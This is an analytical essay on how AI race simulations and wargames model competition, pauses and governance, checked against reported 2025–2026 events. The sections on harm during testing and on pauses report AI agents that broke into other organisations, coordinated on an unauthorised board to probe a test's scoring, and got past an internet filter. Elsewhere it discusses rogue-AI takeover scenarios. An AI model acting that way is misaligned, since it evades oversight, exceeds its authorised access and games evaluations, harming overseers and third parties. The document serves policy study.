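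An organiser can count factions the way political scientists count the effective number of parties in a parliament. They square each party's share of the seats, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Suppose one AI faction has 50 percent of the computing power, four others have 10 percent each, and a million small ones share the remaining 10 percent equally. This world has more than a million factions, but the effective number is about 3.4, which is within the organiser's range.

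But this depends on the largest faction acting as one. If its AIs serve ten groups of customers with conflicting goals, and each group has 5 percent of the world's computing power, the effective number rises to about 15. So the main question is who writes the system prompts for the AIs in a large company's data centres. The organiser's simplification is reasonable if the company uses most of its chips for its own projects, but the reader's objection is stronger if it sells most of its computing power to customers who give the AIs their own instructions.

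Events in the exercise support part of the objection. AIs with different system prompts frequently came into conflict. During a power struggle at an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the system prompt. The game used OpenAI's published specification for its models as a guide, so when the AI wanted to follow the specification, principles such as human rights took priority over obeying the system prompt. A simulation that treats the company and its AIs as one player would leave out this struggle.

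A pause might make the public's AIs more important by giving them time to catch up with the leading company's best model. If they already match it, a pause could still weaken the largest faction by limiting how it uses its chips. A designer can more safely leave out the smaller factions when simulating a full-speed race than when comparing a race with a pause, because the omission may affect only the pause.

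### Deciding whether a plan works

The person who plays the AI in these exercises is less capable than the AI is supposed to be. Adler, who played the AI in one exercise, rolled dice to set its values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival before what was right for humanity. It became more capable each round, including at training its successors. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than his.

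When the person playing a superintelligence proposes a flawed plan, the facilitator can judge the plan as proposed or assume that the AI would have found a way to succeed. Judging it as proposed makes the AI too weak, because a superintelligence would have noticed the flaws. Assuming success makes the outcome depend on how powerful the facilitator thinks a superintelligence would be. Persuasion is especially difficult to simulate, because the person playing the AI can't be superhumanly persuasive. If the person playing a president doubts what the AI says, the AI can persuade the president only if the facilitator declares that it succeeded.

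Small differences in facilitators' judgement compound over a game. Suppose an AI can take over only if five separate steps succeed. A facilitator who gives each step an 80 percent chance will produce a takeover in 33 percent of games, but one who gives each step a 60 percent chance will produce it in only 8 percent. Both could defend every decision they made, and nobody could tell from the endings alone whether the players or the facilitators had caused the difference.

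A longer exercise doesn't necessarily teach players more. Someone who had played an AI Futures Project exercise lasting more than six hours and a similar one lasting an hour and a half thought they had learned about as much from each. In both, they wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to the players' creative strategies, but the facilitator had to make quick decisions. A longer game gives players more opportunities to be creative, so the facilitator may have to make more of these decisions.

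This is only one person's impression, and it concerns how much a player learned. A short game might teach just as much about the pressure to race but leave out an election, a broken treaty or a slow improvement in a competitor's position.

One player liked the idea of rolling dice to choose between technical assumptions that the group considers plausible. A roll could determine, for instance, whether AIs become extremely persuasive before or after they can automate research. The facilitator would still have to apply the result, but their favourite assumption would no longer affect every game. If the organisers recorded the rolls, they could also compare games played under different assumptions.

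### RAND's crisis exercises

An exercise can reduce the need for adjudication by fixing most events in advance. RAND, an American policy research organisation, does this in its Day After AGI exercises, where the players advise the US president on a crisis caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario about rogue AI agents. Each exercise lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. The players play senior members of the National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

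The exercise has only two turns. In the first, a massive cyberattack has hit the United States and the government doesn't know who is responsible. The players discuss courses of action prepared by their imaginary staff and advise the president. In the second, set about a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems around the world, disrupting economies, armed forces and society, and nobody knows their goals. The players then advise the president again.

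Players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the attack. They therefore wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker quickly.

This suggests that uncertainty about who caused an incident matters, and most of the race models leave it out. In Gan's model, for example, a catastrophe ends the race for every company, and nobody has to work out who caused it. In the RAND scenario, a government that wrongly blames China for a rogue AI's actions could start a conflict with its main rival and make it harder to cooperate against the AI. This mistake can't happen in a simulation where all participants immediately learn the cause of each incident. The omission matters most if the simulation is meant to compare agreements between governments, since such an agreement has to survive false accusations.

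RAND designed the exercises to find out what information, capabilities and plans a government would want in such a crisis. The players wanted faster analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, which might require help from AI companies because so many of the experts work there. They also wanted backup communications and infrastructure, and a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, including robots. The exercises do not show how a race would develop, because China appears only as a suspect and no competing team responds to the players' decisions.

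Many players thought that existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that responding effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far might be nearly impossible. Much of this pessimism comes from the scenario's assumption that the agents have already spread through digital systems worldwide. If the government discovered them a month earlier, players might put more money into detection and less into surviving the damage. The list of useful preparations is therefore easier to defend than the players' pessimism about success.

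RAND treats the character of leaders differently from the AI Futures Project. RAND's players represent the interests and responsibilities of their position, but they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. This is reasonable for finding gaps in a government's preparations, because many different officials would face those gaps. The two AI Futures Project exercises suggest that it is less suitable for predicting what a particular government would do.

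Smith and colleagues do not claim that four runs are enough to choose a policy, and they plan to look for trends once RAND has run a scenario often enough. With so few runs, unanimous agreement can be due to chance. If slightly fewer than half of all groups would recommend a certain response, four groups would all recommend it about 5 percent of the time. But a few runs can be enough to find a missing capability, since other people can check whether the government has it without repeating the exercise.

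### Separating one cause from another

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising have seen far more games than most players, but some of them also helped design it. Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox wrote both the 2020 description of the role-play and the account of the 43 games. Even an honest designer who expects races to end badly may write rules that make them end badly, decide close cases the same way, and later recognise the expected pattern.

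Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Both conclusions may well be true, but a game intended to teach people about these problems was likely to produce them. The finding that Taiwan usually didn't decide how the game ended is more persuasive, because it is hard to see why anyone would have designed the game to show it.

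Intelligence Rising also has built-in victory conditions. A player who knows what counts as winning may race for it even if a real government in the same position would settle for second place. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the victory conditions can raise enmity. The recurring races are therefore weak evidence that governments would race under the same circumstances. A designer could test whether the victory conditions contribute to the racing by removing them from some games and asking players to write their own aims before they start.

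The players are not a random sample of decision-makers either. People who give up an afternoon to play an exercise about AI probably take the subject more seriously than the average minister. RAND chooses players for their careers, experience and knowledge, and the players in Adler's exercise drew on their backgrounds in fields such as AI and national security. Such players know things about institutions that the designers may not. But they also know they are in an exercise about dangerous AI, so they are likely to suspect the AI earlier than officials would in real life. Agreeing to a pause has no consequences for them outside the room, so the real pauses of 2026 are better evidence of how readily companies stop.

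Experience with the game can change behaviour too. A player who has watched a secret project destroy a treaty in one game may insist on inspections in the next. If the same people play two games with different scenarios, organisers can't tell how much of the difference in behaviour comes from the new scenario and how much from learning.

Most of these exercises also change many things at once. Two games of Intelligence Rising can differ in their players, dice rolls, secret actions and facilitators' decisions. The AI Futures Project's two exercises deliberately changed which government was cautious, but the AI's goals and the participants could also change. When elections often seem to alter the course of a game, some may have done so only because a player wanted a reason to change policy.

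Averaging over many games would reduce these problems, but it requires more games than organisers usually run. Suppose the AIs win 30 percent of games with one kind of president and 60 percent with another. A researcher would need about 40 games with each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual standard of significance. At the rate of 43 games in four years, this would take more than seven years. Language models could play that many games in a few days, but the results would reflect the models' habits.

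Rare but decisive events are also easy to miss in a small number of games. If a Taiwan crisis decided one game in twenty on average, a set of 17 games would include no such case 42 percent of the time, and a set of 43 would include none 11 percent of the time. A crisis that is "usually not decisive" could still be a risk that a government would want to prepare for, particularly if the rare cases are the worst ones.

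Organisers could learn more from the games they already run by splitting some of them in two. One group would play until just before an election, and the organisers would record each team's position, secret plans and scores. Two new groups would then continue from that record, with the incumbent winning the election in one group and losing it in the other. The AI goals would be the same in both, and the organisers could fix the later dice rolls in advance. The players would still differ, but organisers could learn more about elections from a few dozen such pairs than from the same number of unrelated games.

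The organisers could test adjudication with even less effort by giving several facilitators the same written plan from a past game, without telling them how it turned out, and asking each for the probability that it succeeds. If their estimates for an AI's attempt to persuade a president ranged from 10 to 90 percent, the choice of facilitator could matter more than most of the details that designers argue about.

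## The AI race of 2025 and 2026 as a check on the models

Companies were racing to build advanced AI while researchers were simulating the race, so readers can now compare some of the models' assumptions with events. This works best for assumptions that something never happens, because one clear counterexample refutes them.

### The leader keeps changing

*AI 2027* depicts one American company as 3 to 9 months ahead of the others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team's capability is fixed for the whole race, so a weaker team can get ahead only by taking fewer precautions.

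The leading models in the real race have replaced each other quickly. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of AI capability and tracks which model has the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

These figures are for individual models, however, and a leading model is often replaced by another from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. Some of the changes are also too small to trust, because the count includes increases within the margin of error. In the June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, and each score's uncertainty range is more than 10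 points wide. Anthropic released its model 47 days after OpenAI did. That gap fits AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which estimates the lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months.

The size of the leader's lead matters less for estimating who wins than for estimating the risk. In Gan's model, a company two months ahead of two level rivals wins 37 percent of the time, and one that is six months ahead wins 44 percent. Treating the companies as identical, which would give each a 33 percent chance, is a reasonable simplification for estimating who wins. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, so a designer who assumes a six-month lead when the real one is two months will underestimate the risk.

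A two-month lead could also become a large capability gap later, so the short leads of 2026 do not show that the race would end in a near tie. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a company two months behind the leader has covered only about 60 percent of the capability range when the leader finishes.

Most of the mathematical models also leave out developers who follow the leaders and give their models away. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up when its score is not significantly lower. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap grows to six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies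 don't always release their best systems.

A simulation of a two-week pause can leave out open models with little harm, but the omission matters much more for Gan's common rule, which adds 51 months to the takeoff. Open developers may learn less when the leaders slow down, but even at half their recent speed they would reach the leaders' starting point in 8 to 12 months. After that, the rule would no longer protect anyone from the systems it was meant to delay unless it covered open developers too.

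### Pauses and a shelved release

The companies in Gan's model choose at the start how much research to do and never change it, but real companies stopped several kinds of work in the summer and autumn of 2026.

OpenAI paused parts of its training after some of its AI agents attacked another company in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training through rewards, that prepares its latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

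A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it was pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

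OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters carried on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Other companies slowed down too. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

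Developers therefore do sometimes slow down under competition, but a model that assumes they never do can still get some results right. Two weeks is about 3 percent of an 18-month takeoff. In Gan's model, a delay that long reduces a company's expected payoff by a little over 1 percent, so even a company that badly wants to win could accept it in return for a modest reduction in danger. A modeller estimating roughly how long the race will last can leave out pauses of this size. OpenAI's September pause is harder to leave out because it had no end date.

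The companies may also have stopped for reasons other than fear of a catastrophe. An attack on another company can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. If the companies mainly feared these consequences, they would pause after visible harm but not after a worrying result that only their own researchers had seen. The shelved release is better evidence of caution than the August pause, because the problem appeared in internal tests. But OpenAI had just dealt with two sets of incidents in public, and further incidents caused by a new product would have been especially damaging.

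In February 2026, Anthropic made its policy on pausing depend explicitly on the competition when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will develop and release more dangerous models. Under the old version, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

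This resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the top companies are within two months of each other, Anthropic may rarely have a lead it considers significant. It still stopped some of its work in the summer. A simulation that only lets companies choose between pausing and racing would miss this, because a company can refuse to stop developing AI and still suspend the training runs it considers most dangerous.

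### Why the players never waited

The players of Intelligence Rising seem much less cautious than these companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in 43 games no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. This is unlikely to be chance, because if teams were willing to wait in 7 percent of games, the probability of seeing no delay in 40 games would be only about 5 percent.

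But the players were deciding whether to deploy the last and most powerful system, often on the final turn and with another team about to deploy its own. A team that waited was unlikely to get a later turn in which to benefit, whereas OpenAI can fix GPT-6.1 Astra and release it in a few months, or release a successor. A player who deploys a dangerous system also risks only losing a game, while OpenAI has customers and a legal department to consider.

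Most of the real pauses also affected training and testing, so they are closer to the pauses that players sometimes agreed on before anyone reached the most advanced systems. Those pauses often prevented a catastrophe in the game. The events of 2026 suggest that short pauses at an early stage are realistic, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the players' early pauses "perhaps less realistic" in 2024. The events provide almost no evidence about what a company would do near the end of the race, and the players' behaviour is still the more relevant warning about that stage.

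### Harm during testing

In many of the models, including those by Armstrong and colleagues and by Tan, AI can cause harm only when a competitor wins or deploys its system. In Intelligence Rising, when a team deploys its most advanced system, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe.

The attack in July 2026 started during an evaluation of AI agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that agents it had been evaluating had probably done it between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

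METR investigated the attack independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April.

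A modeller who only wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe under one fixed policy can still replace many small risks along the way with a single large one at the end. This simplification fails when the modeller compares policies that delay different things. For example, a rule that postpones releases but lets companies continue training and testing looks safe in a model where danger begins at deployment, but the Hugging Face attack could have happened under such a rule.

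It also contradicts Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a firm's hidden AI systems add no danger until the firm deploys them. If hidden systems can escape during testing, a firm that secretly breaks its promise to pace faces the danger straight away, and an accident may reveal what it has been doing. Both effects make cheating less attractive, so pacing could probably survive a longer delay in detection than their equations allow.

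The attack was still far from a catastrophe, and nobody can calculate the probability of one from a handful of smaller incidents. But the incidents do show that a race can include warnings. In Gan's model, the only possible accident destroys every company's stake, so nobody ever learns from one.

An early warning reduces the danger more than a late one. Suppose an incident during Gan's takeoff leads to measures that halve the danger still to come. If the incident happens three months before the end, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 percent. If it happens one month before the end, the probability falls only to 65 percent. The real benefit might be smaller, because Gan's companies speed up when better safety research makes the race less dangerous, and they might react to these measures the same way.

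Governments can also lose interest between warnings. In some games of Intelligence Rising, players took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect real governments could become complacent in the same way and might need a warning incident before they pay attention again. They think states that wait for such an incident may struggle to govern advanced AI well. A designer who adds warning incidents should therefore let attention fade after each one, or the simulation will overstate how much the incidents help.

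### Governments and the companies' incentives

Most of the mathematical models have no government that could restrain its own companies. Intelligence Rising has such governments, but they mostly react to problems after companies have created them, partly because the designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead and cause new problems unless governments regulate or plan in advance.

The American government acted about eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan sets out its terms. Each company is to have

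- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended,
- an internal team that checks that the controls work,
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, and
- an independent committee of its board to review the results.

The signatories also plan regular meetings to agree on safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It acknowledges that governments might later make the four steps law, but neither the accord nor such a law would limit how fast a company develops AI.

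A company that speeds up therefore gains about as much as it did before the accord, which is why Gan's model predicts no slowdown. The accord also can't explain the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, which began before it. It could still have an indirect effect, because a board may find it harder to approve a risky release after an outside auditor has objected in writing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators can make restraint easier to sustain by showing each firm what its rival is doing. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audits, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

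Audits are central to the accord, but players of Intelligence Rising rarely made them a priority. The exercise was right that governments tend to react, but less accurate about which measure they would choose.

A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments are to have a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

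An incident channel could help prevent false accusations like the one possible in RAND's scenario. The announced terms do not limit development, so they give companies in either country no new reason to expect their foreign rivals to slow down. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The talks may matter more later. In Intelligence Rising, governments that began negotiating near the end of the race usually failed to find terms both could accept. Even when they agreed to slow down, at least one team usually tried to cheat, and the facilitator made cheating easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Teams had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and eventually signed a treaty with strict verification. The dialogue could start such a process, but in early October 2026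 it was less than two weeks old.

Leaving out both agreements probably changes little in a simulation of how hard companies raced in the autumn of 2026. But a simulation of how an AI incident might turn into a conflict between states should include the channel, because it could change the outcome even if every company keeps moving at the same speed.

### How fast the race went

Designers also have to choose how fast AI progresses. *AI 2027* made many dated predictions, and in early 2026 its creator, the AI Futures Project, graded the ones for 2025. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

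| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent.

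How closely progress matched the scenario also depends on what the scenario is taken to have predicted. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 66 percent as fast as the curve AI Futures Project had published, because that curve contained an error. Progress on AI's contribution to research was also behind the prediction, mainly because the organisation had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. A later review in 2026 put the overall pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's, after dropping some of the older predictions.

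Intelligence Rising's designers made the opposite mistake in their own forecasts. In 2019, they deliberately made progress in the game faster than they expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously and the political situation would still look familiar at the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later found the sped-up version "surprisingly more accurate", but they don't give a figure, and they are judging their own game. They also chose the speed for teaching rather than as a forecast, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well the game would predict the next five years.

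An error of this size would not necessarily change which policy looks best. If Gan's 18-month takeoff ran at 65 percent speed, it would last about 28 months, which is still within the 9 to 36 months in which a common rule is much safer than racing. This is only an illustration, because the graders measured progress before the takeoff, and the takeoff itself could be faster or slower.

*AI 2027* sets the whole takeoff in 2027, a year with no American presidential election. AI Futures Project calculates that at 65 percent of this pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both periods include the November 2028 election and the inauguration that follows. Since elections often changed the course of Intelligence Rising games, a designer who gets the pace wrong by a third could leave out one of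 the most important events.

### One race, run once

One history can show that an assumption is false, but it cannot show what would have happened if a single factor had been different. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack may not have been the only cause. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The same day, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It might have stopped some training even without the attack, or the attack might have led to a much shorter pause if Astra had been weaker.

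Comparing OpenAI with a company whose agents had not attacked anyone doesn't reliably isolate the effect of an incident. The second company's managers read about the attack too, and they may have tightened their own controls because of it.

The record is also weak evidence for choosing between models that predict probabilities. Suppose one model gives a company a 60 percent chance of pausing after an incident like this, and another gives it 30 percent. Someone who thought the two models equally likely to be right should now favour the first by two to one, which is far from enough to reject the second. The pause rules out only a model in which companies never pause.

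All of these events also happened while companies could expect to compete for at least another year. A company that stops for two weeks in August can try to catch up in September. Near the end of a takeoff, when half of all the progress may happen in the last three months, the same pause could make it lose the race. A rule that describes the pauses of 2026 perfectly may therefore fail near the end of a takeoff, when its accuracy matters most.

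Modellers can learn more from the next pause if they write down beforehand what they expect competitors to do. In Gan's model, rivals slow down partially when one company almost stops its research, whereas under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a rival that is behind keeps racing until it has caught up. To tell these responses apart, outsiders would need to know how the companies divide their computing power, which companies don't normally publish.
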